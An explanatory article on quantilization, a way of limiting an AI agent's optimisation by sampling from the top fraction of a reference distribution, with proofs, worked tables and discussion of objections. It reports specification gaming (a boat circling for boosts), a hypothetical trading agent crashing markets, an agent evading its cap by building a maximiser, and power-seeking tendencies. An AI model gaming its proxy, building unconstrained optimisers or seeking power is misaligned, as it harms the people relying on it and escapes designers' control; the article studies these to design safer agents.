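# Quantilization: limiting optimisation with a reference distribution, step by step or over whole episodes

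## What a quantilizer does

A quantilizer is a decision-making agent, usually an AI system, designed to pursue its goal only to a limited extent. It picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent of the actions that, say, a human in its place might take, whereas the textbook rational agent always takes the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor worked out the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in California. She had in mind designers who have given a capable system a goal with a mistake in it and do not know where the mistake is.

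### Maximising a flawed score

The textbook model is expected-utility maximisation. A utility function assigns a number to every possible consequence of a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a full description of a consequence technically covers the entire world the decision-maker ends up in, though authors often leave out whatever the decision will not change. An agent rarely knows which consequence will follow from an action, so it calculates the action's expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

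Maximising utility works well if the utility function is right, but people want more things than they manage to write down. The agent therefore receives a proxy utility, a score that may differ from what its designers want. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't mention market crashes. A maximiser would cause a crash if doing so were profitable.

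Milder versions of this have already happened. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes a program that learned the racing game CoastRunners by trial and error. It learned to travel in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race. In another of his cases, simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and reached high speeds by falling over. Both systems raised the score as their designers had asked, without malfunctioning.

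The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms behind it. One is fairly harmless: a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets players somewhat worse than their height suggests, because height and ability correlate imperfectly. Quantilization targets a more harmful mechanism, extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimisation pushes the agent out of the range of options where the proxy and the goal go together and into a region where their relation is quite different. Mild optimisation may not reveal this region, so a weak agent can pass every test.

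*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives about the smallest possible example of a proxy reward that fails when maximised. A text generator produces three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives a weight of 0.6 to true acceptability and 0.4 to a spurious feature that is abundant in the rare output, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly and correlates positively with acceptability over the generator's ordinary behaviour, so a designer who checked it on typical outputs would be satisfied. But a maximiser picks the third output, which is the worst, and this lowers acceptability from the generator's average of 0.743 to 0.4.

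Hard optimisation of a proxy does not always make the result worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates the cases by comparing the tails of two distributions, the true goal's and the proxy error's. A distribution with a heavy tail produces extreme values relatively often. If the goal has the heavier tail, a very high score is mostly due to the goal, and hard optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, the gains first shrink to nothing, and then further optimisation makes the expected result worse. This is hard for a designer to check, because tails consist of rare events, which ordinary testing seldom turns up.

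*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the designers use an astronomical number of bits to specify that proxy. A policy chosen with no information would do better. The paper also shows that, with a modest number of bits, an agent that stays close enough to a uniform distribution over a set of policies can improve on the status quo. Its constraint is soft, unlike the quantilizer's, but in both cases a proxy too crude to maximise may still be worth optimising a little.

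### Rank, cut, sample

Besides the proxy utility, a quantilizer needs a reference distribution and a number *q*. The reference distribution gives each option a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The number *q*, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the reference distribution that the agent will use.

The agent ranks the options by expected proxy utility, from highest to lowest. It goes down the list, adding up reference probabilities until the total reaches *q*, and discards the rest. It then samples from the remaining options in proportion to their reference probabilities, dividing each by *q* so that they sum to one. "The top tenth" is measured by probability, not by the number of options, so a million bizarre plans that a human would almost never try may together take up very little of it.

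In this example, five actions have proxy utilities from 1 to 5 and reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02, so higher-scoring actions are rarer. The table gives the probability that the quantilizer chooses each action for several values of *q*.

| Action | Proxy utility | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
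| Fourth | 4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected proxy utility | | 2.02 | 2.84 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |

With *q* = 0.2, the fifth and fourth actions together use 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10 of the available 0.20. The third action has a reference probability of 0.2, but only 0.10 remains, so only half of that probability is included. Dividing by 0.2 gives the fifth, fourth and third actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Expected proxy utility rises from 2.02 under the reference distribution to 3.6 under the quantilizer.

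The action at the boundary therefore gets whatever the actions above it have left over. In Carey's definition, with *D*(*a*) for the reference probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's, this reads:

- *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action above the boundary;
- *Q*(*b*) = 1 − (the sum of *D*(*a*) over all actions above *b*)/*q* for the boundary action *b*;
- *Q*(*a*) = 0 for every action below it.

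A quantilizer needs a rule for dividing probability between actions with equal utility. Suppose the third action were two actions, both with utility 3, whose reference probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05. Carey allows an arbitrary order between them, which could give all of the remaining 0.5 probability to the first and none to the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides it in proportion to the reference distribution, so they get 0.375 and 0.125. Both rules give the same expected proxy utility, but the true utility may differ if one of the two actions has a flaw that the proxy misses.

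The outer columns of the table show the two extremes. At *q* = 1 no actions are cut, and the agent imitates the reference distribution. As *q* approaches 0 the agent becomes a maximiser, but only within the reference distribution's support (the actions with positive reference probability). In the example this happens once *q* falls to 0.02. Adding a sixth action with a utility of 1,000 and a reference probability of zero would change nothing in the table, because the agent would not choose it at any value of *q*.

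### What the cut limits

Between the extremes, a quantilizer usefully limits how much it raises the probability of any single action. With *q* = 0.2, the fifth action's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.1, five times its reference probability. The fourth action's probability also rises by a factor of five, and the third's by a factor of two and a half. The largest such factor is the agent's cap, which is 1/*q* for a quantilizer. A maximiser would make the fifth action fifty times as likely as it was under the reference distribution.

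The cap matters because it limits the average hidden cost. An option's hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy utility overstates its true utility, such as the damage from the market crash that the trading agent's score leaves out. Nobody can list these costs beforehand, or they would already be in the utility function. But an agent that makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely cannot raise the average hidden cost by more than that factor, whichever options carry the costs.

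This is only reassuring if the average was low to begin with. In his post *When to use quantilization*, Carey expects it to be low because a teacher may well leave some possible failures out of the reward function, but ought not to commit those same failures all the time when demonstrating the task. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even if no apple has been inspected. But the comparison leaves out the ranking. If the rotten apple is also the shiniest, it stays in the heap each time the duller apples are removed, and its share of the heap grows.

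In the three-output text generator, lowering *q* first raises average acceptability and then reduces it. With *q* = 0.5, the rare bad output takes up 0.02 of the available 0.5 probability and the best output fills the other 0.48. The agent then produces the best output 96 per cent of the time, and average acceptability rises from 0.743 to 0.88. It is 0.80 with *q* = 0.1, still better than imitation, but 0.70 with *q* = 0.05, which is worse. From *q* = 0.02 downwards, the agent produces only the bad output. Average reward rises throughout, so the designer, who can see the reward but not the acceptability, cannot tell from it where acceptability starts to fall.

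### Where the idea came from, and satisficing

Taylor published the idea on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites for AI alignment research. The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* lists a first post from 28 September 2015 and a second from 9 January 2016; the second presents quantilizers as a way of avoiding Goodhart's law. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, went to a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16, a large AI conference. In 2017 work on planning that Carey points to, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at much the same procedure. The unreliable score in their work is the performance that a learned model of the world predicts for a plan.

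MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, and illustrates it with a system meant to cure cancer. One way to reduce cancer rates is to make people die of something else first. A carelessly written utility function might score that plan highly, but hardly any human researcher would attempt it, so a reference distribution based on human researchers gives it almost no probability and the quantilizer seldom picks it. The utility function still steers the quantilizer towards the better plans that researchers might try, including some that few of them would.

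MIRI also calls quantilization a formalisation of satisficing, an idea that *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, traces to Herbert Simon in 1955. A satisficer searches for an option that meets a standard of "good enough", called an aspiration level, rather than the best option. According to the survey, satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the odds are known, but can do very well under uncertainty. Using a proxy with errors in unknown places looks more like uncertainty than risk.

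The two rules still differ, because a quantilizer's definition fixes the probability of each action and a satisficer's does not. In the five-action example, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 3 may take the third, fourth or fifth action, depending on how it searches. If it takes the fifth every time, it satisfies its rule but behaves exactly like a maximiser. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 chooses among the same three actions, but takes the fifth with probability 0.1. A satisficer's rule also doesn't restrict what it builds, and *Soft optimizer* observes that it may construct a maximiser as readily as another satisficer.

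Someone has to choose an aspiration level as an amount of utility, and if they set it too high, only extreme options qualify. A quantilizer's threshold is the utility at which the top *q* of the reference distribution begins, so it depends on the utilities of the options in that distribution.

### From one choice to many

So far the agent has made one choice, but most tasks involve a long series of them. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and perhaps a reward, and the agent acts again. An episode is one complete run of this loop, such as a single boat race. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives, for every possible history, the next action or a probability for each possible next action. A model of how a human would continue from any history can serve as a reference policy, which gives a separate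 reference distribution for each step.

The definition of a quantilizer leaves open which of these objects the "options" are. Carey, who tested quantilizers on video games and simulated robots, treats an entire policy as one option and scores it by its total reward over the episode. One could equally well apply the procedure to each action in turn. These choices produce different agents, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. So someone who wants to quantilize the racing boat with a cap of 10 must first decide whether the limit of ten times the human frequency applies to a single turn of the wheel, a way of steering the whole race, or the time spent at any one spot on the course.

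## The guarantee for one decision, and how to set the fraction

When an agent decides only once, its options are the available actions, and Taylor's two main theorems apply directly: the cap limits the average hidden cost, and no other strategy with the same cap achieves more proxy utility. The proofs are short enough to give in full, and they lead to a formula for *q*.

### The bound on hidden cost

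Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of action *a*, so that its true utility is *U*(*a*) − *c*(*a*), where *U* is the proxy utility. We assume for now that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overstate an action's value but never understates it.

The proof rests on the cap, which is that *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Above the boundary the two sides are equal by definition, and below it *Q*(*a*) is zero. The boundary action's reference probability and those of the actions above it add up to at least *q*, since this is where the running total reaches *q*, so the remainder it receives cannot exceed its own *D*(*a*)/*q*. With Σ for the sum over all actions, it follows that

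Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's average hidden cost, and the right side is 1/*q* times the reference distribution's. MIRI gives the examples of *q* = 0.1, where the quantilizer's average cost is at most 10 times the reference distribution's, and *q* = 0.01, where it is at most 100 times.

The cost can be any quantity that is never negative. If it is 1 for a disastrous action and 0 for every other, the average cost is the probability of disaster. If a human would choose a disastrous action once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most once in 1,000. The quantilizer's average cost reaches 1/*q* times the human's only if all the costs lie among the options it kept. If the costs are spread evenly over the ranking, its average cost is no higher than the human's.

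This proof doesn't use the ranking. An agent that sampled from the worst tenth of actions instead of the best would have the same bound. The ranking affects how much utility the agent gets under the cap.

### Why no strategy with the same cap does better

Let *S* be any strategy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to the actions, that also satisfies *S*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* everywhere. Let *M* be the proxy utility of the quantilizer's boundary action. The proof compares the two strategies one action at a time:

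- If *U*(*a*) is above *M*, the quantilizer gives the action as much probability as the cap allows, so *Q*(*a*) − *S*(*a*) is zero or positive.
- If *U*(*a*) is below *M*, the quantilizer gives it nothing, so *Q*(*a*) − *S*(*a*) is zero or negative.
- If *U*(*a*) equals *M*, then *U*(*a*) − *M* is zero.

In every case the product (*Q*(*a*) − *S*(*a*))(*U*(*a*) − *M*) is at least zero, so its sum over all actions is also at least zero. The probabilities in *Q* and in *S* each sum to one, so the terms with *M* cancel, leaving Σ *Q*(*a*)*U*(*a*) ≥ Σ *S*(*a*)*U*(*a*). The quantilizer's expected proxy utility is therefore at least as high as that of *S*.

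A smoother rule than quantilization multiplies each action's reference probability by *e* to the power of its proxy utility, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It never discards an action completely. In the example with five actions, whose proxy utilities run from 1 to 5, the rule makes the fifth action 10.1 times as likely as before, which is the largest increase for any action and therefore its cap. Its expected proxy utility is 3.40, compared with 4.20 for a quantilizer with the same cap.

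A strategy that breaks the cap can't guarantee an average hidden cost of at most ε/*q*. Suppose *S*(*a*), the strategy's probability of taking some action *a*, is more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. An adversary who knows the strategy can place the hidden costs anywhere, subject only to the error budget ε, the upper limit on the average hidden cost under the reference distribution. The adversary puts a cost of ε/*D*(*a*) on that action and none on any other. The reference distribution's average cost is then exactly ε, while the strategy's is ε*S*(*a*)/*D*(*a*), which is more than ε/*q*. If *D*(*a*) is zero, the adversary can make the action's cost as large as they like, because it adds nothing to the reference average.

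With a budget of 0.1 in the five-action example, the adversary can put a cost of 5 on the fifth action. A maximiser takes that action every time, so its true utility is zero.

This is also why the agent has to randomise. An agent that always takes the same action has a cap of 1/*D*(*a*), however it chose that action. Even for the most common of the five actions, the cap is 2.5. Carey points out that many combinations of imitation and optimisation fail here, such as algorithms that pick the action with the best weighted sum of the two objectives. As the number of actions approaches a continuum, the reference probability of any single action goes to zero, so the possible loss grows without limit.

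The adversary does the most damage by putting its whole budget on the action whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor. A strategy's worst case is therefore its expected proxy utility minus its cap times ε. For any given cap, a quantilizer gets the most expected proxy utility, so some quantilizer has the best worst case of any strategy, and the designer only has to choose the fraction.

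### Setting the fraction from the error budget

Let *m*(*q*) be the mean proxy utility of the top *q* of the reference distribution. The guaranteed true utility is

*G*(*q*) = *m*(*q*) − ε/*q*.

A smaller *q* raises both terms, so the designer gains proxy utility but risks more hidden cost. If the designer widens the cut slightly to let in a thin slice of options with utility *u*, the new guarantee is an average of the old guarantee and *u*, weighted by *q* and the slice's probability respectively. Widening therefore raises the guarantee as long as *u* exceeds it, and lowers it after that. At the best *q*, *u* and the guarantee are equal, and *b* denotes their common value.

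Setting *G*(*q*) = *b* and multiplying by *q* gives *q*(*m*(*q*) − *b*) = ε. The left side is the average, over the whole reference distribution, of the amount by which an option's utility exceeds *b*, with options below *b* counting as zero. In the usual notation, with E for the average under the reference distribution,

E[max(*U* − *b*, 0)] = ε.

The designer solves this for *b* and sets *q* to the probability that the reference distribution produces an option scoring above *b*. With this *q*, *b* is both the threshold and the guarantee.

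Suppose *U* is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution. The average excess over *b* is then (1 − *b*)²/2. Setting this equal to the budget ε gives *b* = 1 − √(2ε) and *q* = √(2ε). A budget of 0.005 gives *q* = 0.1 and a guarantee of 0.9. The table shows other choices of *q* for the same budget.

| *q* | Mean proxy utility | Largest average hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
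| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.005 | 0.9975 | 1 | −0.0025 |

Setting *q* twice too large or half as large as it should be lowers the guarantee by only 0.025, but setting it ten times too small makes the guarantee no better than imitation's. If the designer had misjudged the budget and it was really 0.02, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would guarantee 0.75, when the designer expected 0.9. The best choice, *q* = 0.2, would guarantee only modestly more, at 0.8.

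The formula also works when there are only a few options. In the five-action example with a budget of 0.1, the threshold is 3.2. The fifth action exceeds it by 1.8 and the fourth by 0.8, and 0.02 × 1.8 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.1, which matches the budget. Those two actions make up a tenth of the reference distribution, so *q* = 0.1, and the guarantee is 4.2 − 0.1/0.1 = 3.2.

Imitation is best when even the lowest-scoring option in the reference distribution scores at least as high as the guarantee. This happens when ε is at least the difference between the mean and the lowest proxy utility, which is 0.5 in the uniform example and 1.02 in the five-action one. If the proxy scores all the options about the same, imitation is best even when ε is small, because departing from the human gains little.

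At the other extreme, a budget of zero lets the agent maximise freely within the support, because no option there can have a cost. With finitely many options, the agent can still maximise freely when the budget is positive but very small (up to 0.02 in the five-action example). With a continuous range of options and a highest possible utility, it can't do so under any positive budget, because ε/*q* grows without limit as *q* shrinks, but utility does not.

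The best *q* for a budget also does at least as well as imitation for every pattern of costs within that budget, which is a stronger result than the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the true average cost under the reference distribution is κ, between 0 and ε. Imitation gets exactly *m*(1) − κ, and the quantilizer gets at least *m*(*q*) − κ/*q*. The quantilizer's guaranteed advantage is smallest when κ = ε, and it cannot be negative there because otherwise *q* = 1 would have been the better choice.

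Doing at least as well as the human may not be good enough. If doing nothing has a known true utility of zero, the designer should let the agent act only when *b* is above zero.

All this assumes that someone knows ε. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen proposes taking it from a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on a learned model's average error on new cases resembling its training data. The agent then optimises as hard as its proxy's reliability allows, and less hard in unfamiliar situations. Operators will be tempted to keep lowering *q* while nothing goes wrong, and they have less excuse to do so if the value was calculated than if it was picked by hand. But the bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the training data, so it doesn't give ε if that was not the reference distribution.

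### When the proxy can also understate the truth

Real proxies omit benefits as well as harms. Carey splits true utility into an explicit reward that the agent receives and an implicit reward that it does not. The analysis assumes that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that the average implicit reward under the reference distribution is at least −ε. Which strategy has the best guarantee then depends on the range of the implicit reward.

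Quantilization remains the best strategy if the implicit reward has an upper limit *h*. Adding *h* to every proxy utility gives a proxy that never understates the true utility and has an average hidden cost of at most ε + *h*, so the earlier theorems apply with this larger budget. Subtracting the worst-case cost, (ε + *h*)/*q*, from the raised utility, *m*(*q*) + *h*, gives Carey's formula for the guaranteed true utility, *m*(*q*) − ε/*q* − (1 − *q*)*h*/*q*. A larger *h* makes the best *q* larger, which keeps the agent closer to imitation.

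The formula can be too cautious, as the text generator with three possible outputs shows. Its best output has a reward of 0.62 but a true acceptability of 0.9. Raising all rewards by the difference, 0.28, leaves hidden costs of 0, 0.16 and 0.52, with an average of 0.089. The mean reward exceeds the lowest reward by only 0.072, which is less than the average cost, so the formula gives imitation. Imitation has an average acceptability of 0.743, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would reach 0.88. The formula is this cautious because it must cover the case where the whole average cost falls on the two top-scoring outputs, whereas most of this generator's cost falls on the lowest-scoring one.

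Suppose instead that no action can lose more than a fixed amount *L*, while unseen benefits have no upper limit. A maximiser guarantees the highest proxy utility minus *L*, and an imitator guarantees the mean proxy utility minus ε. A quantilizer has a worse guarantee than the maximiser, because the adversary can put a loss of *L* on every action the quantilizer kept and offset it with a huge benefit on an action it discarded, so that the reference average stays within the budget. With *U* uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.005, maximising has the better guarantee when *L* is below 0.505, and imitation does when *L* is above 0.505.

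As printed, Carey's theorem for this case puts every strategy's worst case below both guarantees, but the last step of the proof only shows that the worst case cannot exceed the larger of the two. This weaker bound is still enough to conclude that one of the two extremes is best.

If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitating the reference distribution keeps a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the reference distribution and another less often. The adversary can put a loss on the first action and a benefit on the second, sized so that they cancel under the reference distribution. Suppose, in the five-action example, that the fifth action has a hidden loss of 50 and the first a hidden benefit of 2.5. The human takes them with probabilities 0.02 and 0.4, so the average is −1 + 1 = 0. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 takes the fifth with probability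 0.1 and never takes the first, so it loses 5 on average. Multiplying both hidden values by a thousand leaves the human's average at 0 but raises the quantilizer's average loss to 5,000.

This counterexample depends on limiting the signed average error, in which benefits offset losses. If the designer can instead limit the average absolute error to ε, the 1/*q* bound holds again. Absolute errors are never negative, so the first proof applies to them, and the true utility falls short of the proxy by at most ε/*q* on average. Unseen benefits don't help the adversary under this limit, so the threshold formula also holds. A generalisation bound on absolute error is one such limit.

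It is less clear whether real decisions satisfy such a limit. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Butterfly effects could cause this, because an everyday human action might have enormous consequences, good or bad, that the human cannot foresee but a very capable system could. For a human, the good and bad consequences cancel out on average, but a quantilizer that selects among those actions may keep the bad ones and lose the good ones that balanced them. For a task with astronomical stakes, a designer would need some reason to think that the errors are small, not just that they balance.

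### When every high-scoring option is bad

Quantilization works best when most options are mediocre and harmless, a smaller group scores well and is still harmless, and a very few score highest and do great damage. An intermediate *q* can then favour the options that score well and are harmless. If *q* is too large, mediocre options dominate the sample, and if it is too small, only the damaging ones are left.

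With some proxies, no value of *q* improves on imitating the human, because the only way to score highly is to do harm. Suppose *U* is again uniform between 0 and 1 and every option's hidden cost is twice its proxy utility, so that true utility is the proxy with its sign reversed. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has an average true utility of −0.95, compared with −0.5 for the human, and the average gets steadily worse as *q* falls from 1.

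This is consistent with the theorems. The average hidden cost under the reference distribution is 1 here, and with that budget the formula gives *q* = 1 and a guarantee of −0.5, so a designer who has the option of doing nothing should take it. A designer who assumed a budget of 0.005 would have chosen *q* = 0.1 and expected 0.9. The formula doesn't detect a bad proxy, so someone has to notice that the average cost is high, even though that cost is hidden by definition.

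One alternative is to sample from all actions whose utility is within a set percentage of the maximum. Such an agent is less likely to settle for mediocre options, but more likely to have only harmful ones to choose from, and it has no fixed cap. In the five-action example, only the fifth action is within ten per cent of the maximum, so the agent becomes a maximiser.

A more promising remedy is to choose a task with many safe, high-scoring options. For example, the operators might give an AI a utility function that rewards making one paperclip and nothing more, along with a manipulator arm and equipment for melting and stretching steel. If people can see how to make a paperclip with this equipment, at least one safe plan gets the top score, and many similar plans probably come close. The remedy relies on people's predictions about what is safe, and it suits tasks that people could more or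 less do themselves.

### Cutting off the top of the ranking

If the worst options are at the very top of the distribution, leaving them in seems odd. Alex Altair asked in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) why the agent should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the 99th-percentile action.

Excluding the top 1% of actions makes the guarantee worse if the error budget is the only assumption. With *U* uniform and ε = 0.005, the band between the 90th and 99th percentiles has a mean proxy utility of 0.945 instead of 0.95. It contains only 0.09 of the reference probability, so the cap rises from 10 to 11.1, the largest average hidden cost rises from 0.05 to 0.056, and the guarantee falls from 0.9 to 0.889. The budget doesn't restrict where the costs fall, so they could just as well lie immediately below the 99th percentile. If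 the options are continuous, always taking the 99th-percentile action removes the guarantee entirely, because that action has a reference probability of zero.

Gillen replies in the same thread that a quantilizer is optimal for the assumption that the proxy is accurate on average under the reference distribution. If the designer has reason to believe that the proxy's accuracy falls faster than this towards the top, cutting off the top can be optimal. For example, if the whole budget of 0.005 lies in the top one per cent, as a cost of 0.5 on each option there, the ordinary quantilizer gets a true utility of 0.9 and the band gets 0.945.

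If the designer knows still more, the agent does not need to randomise. When the proxy equals the true utility plus heavy-tailed noise, and the designer knows the distributions of both, they can calculate the best percentile and have the agent always choose the action at that percentile. Gillen warns that the best percentile can be quite sensitive to small errors in those distributions, particularly the distribution of the true utility. He is also unsatisfied with the usual reason for preparing for the worst case, and invites others to find alternatives.

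Another reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* accepts cutting off the upper end for a task such as stacking blocks, where the 99th percentile of human performance is good enough and most of the danger lies in freak cases above it. The cut would not work for curing cancer, because humans hardly ever achieve what the task requires, and an agent restricted to likely actions cannot do something very unlikely.

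### Is a quantilizer a maximiser with a small output?

Another objection is that quantilization is nothing new, even if the theorems are correct. On this view, a quantilizer is in practice a perfect maximiser limited to about log₂(1/*q*) bits of output, which is 3.3 bits for *q* = 0.1, 6.6 for *q* = 0.01 and 20 for *q* = one in a million. Alignment researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and had not been satisfied with that method, so if the two are equivalent, quantilization should be no more satisfactory.

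The argument for equivalence has two parts. First, suppose a pseudo-random generator samples a long, fixed list of strategies from the reference distribution. Roughly the first 1/*q* entries probably include one from the top *q*, and the maximiser can identify it by its position, which takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits. A maximiser with that many bits therefore does about as well as the quantilizer. Second, suppose the reference distribution assigns a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to any strategy that takes *n* bits to describe. Then a quantilizer with *q* of about 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best *n*-bit strategy. Both parts hold up to a constant number of extra bits.

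The second half needs a special reference distribution, something like random computer programs, and the objection is strong in that case. Random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor almost every time. If a plan for making coffee takes 1,000 bits to describe, *q* has to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the robot to make any coffee, and the resulting cap of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is too high to protect anyone.

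The numbers are very different when the reference distribution is human behaviour. Suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 always succeeds, as long as the proxy ranks successes above failures, and its cap is 4. The corresponding maximiser uses its two bits to pick the best of four samples of human behaviour, and succeeds 15 times out of 16.

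With four fresh samples each time, this maximiser obeys the quantilizer's bound, because it can only take an action that appears among the samples, and the chance of that is at most four times the action's reference probability. So the equivalence is roughly right, but it does not make quantilization unsafe. Using two bits to choose between four human attempts at making coffee can do little harm, whereas a system that uses a thousand bits to specify arbitrary motor commands can do a great deal.

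## Choosing the reference distribution

A reference distribution needs to have a low average hidden cost and to give useful options enough probability that a quantilizer with a moderate *q* can find them. For making coffee, human joystick control meets the second requirement, but random motor commands don't.

### Safe and useful at once

Suppose only one plan completes the task, and its reference probability is one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes the plan at most 100 times as likely, so it picks the plan at most once in 10,000 decisions. To have the agent pick it every time, the designer would have to raise that limit to a million. If the designer accepts a one per cent risk of disaster, the reference distribution's own risk must then be no more than one in 100 million. If useful plans had a total reference probability of one in a hundred, a limit of 100 would be enough,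 and the reference risk could be as high as one in 10,000.

The important property of a reference distribution is therefore how common disasters are compared with useful plans. A designer can't improve this ratio by adding harmless options. Suppose the designer gives 99 per cent of the probability to a new idle action. The average hidden cost falls to a hundredth of what it was, but so does the probability of every useful plan, so the designer has to divide *q* by 100 to get the same work done. As long as idling scores below the threshold, the new quantilizer then behaves exactly like the old one.

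Operators can also undo the effect of the padding without changing *q*. If the agent mostly produces something dull, they will probably rerun it until it does something interesting, which amounts to sampling only from the interesting plans. So the reference distribution has to be safe even when restricted to plans that accomplish something.

### Human demonstrations

Human behaviour is the obvious candidate for the reference distribution in tasks that people already do. The guarantee is useful if people seldom cause hidden harm in the task and the agent works in the same setting, with the same controls. The setting can even help by excluding some harmful actions. For example, someone steering a robot by joystick can't rewrite its software, so that action has zero probability in the reference distribution.

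It is hard to establish that the harm is rare enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that disasters happen less than once in 100 million decisions, someone needs a record of about 300 million independent decisions without a disaster. Such records may exist for driving or routine surgery, but for a new task someone would have to collect them by letting people or machines act many times and accepting any harm that results. The record also contains only the harms that somebody noticed, so it probably misses hidden ones.

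People may also be too predictable. If nearly everyone does the same thing in a situation, a perfect model of human behaviour gives that action a probability of, say, 0.999. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then takes a different action at most one per cent of the time, however well the alternatives score. The operators could ask people to vary their behaviour, but it isn't clear how to do this well, and the extra options are only as safe as the method used to produce them.

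Taylor's warning about ordinary actions with very high or very low expected utility applies even to a perfect record of human behaviour, so collecting more demonstrations doesn't help. A designer can instead pick a narrow task, such as stacking blocks, in which no ordinary action has enormous consequences. MIRI also mentions a variant by Taylor, targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain.

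### Plans drawn by simplicity

A designer who wants plans that people would never think of can sample from plans or computer programs directly. A uniform distribution gives every plan on a finite list the same probability, while a simplicity-weighted one (roughly 2⁻ⁿ for a program of *n* bits) favours short programs. Most random programs do nothing significant, so the average harm that the score misses may be very low. But these programs lower the average without making the high-scoring plans any safer, and the guarantee is useful only if harmless plans are much more common than harmful ones among those that score well.

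A reference distribution that favours short plans may make building an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest, more probable than doing the task directly. A plan that spells out every step of a difficult task is long, but a plan to build an optimiser can be short because the search will find the steps. If the explicit plan takes 1,000 bits, the optimiser takes 300, and each extra bit halves a plan's probability, then the optimiser is 2⁷⁰⁰ times as probable. Simple distributions over plans don't clearly separate plans that build optimisers from plans that don't, so "build an optimiser" may take up most of the probability near the top of the ranking. A quantilizer that chose such a plan would in effect hand its task to a maximiser, which need not randomise or respect any cap.

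MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids the delegation problem if handing decisions to a maximiser is bizarre by the standards of the reference distribution. This argument is sound. If such plans do great harm and the average hidden harm under the distribution is low, they must be rare, and the 1/*q* bound covers them like any other harmful option. But someone still has to show that the average is low, and a distribution based on simplicity gives no reason to think it is. Human behaviour is probably a better reference in this respect, but AI researchers build optimisers as part of their job. A quantilizer that used their behaviour as its reference would rank building a maximiser above building another quantilizer whenever it expected the maximiser to score more.

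### Power-seeking under a uniform distribution

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a theorem about a further problem with a uniform reference distribution. In the theorem, the options are lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). Let *A* be a small set of options and *B* a larger one that contains *n* copies of *A*. For each copy, there is a way of swapping outcomes that turns *A* into that copy and leaves the other copies and the full set of options unchanged.

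Of all the ways to shuffle a utility function's values among the outcomes, those that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from *B* than from *A* outnumber those with the opposite effect by at least *n* to one. This is true for any utility function and every *q*.

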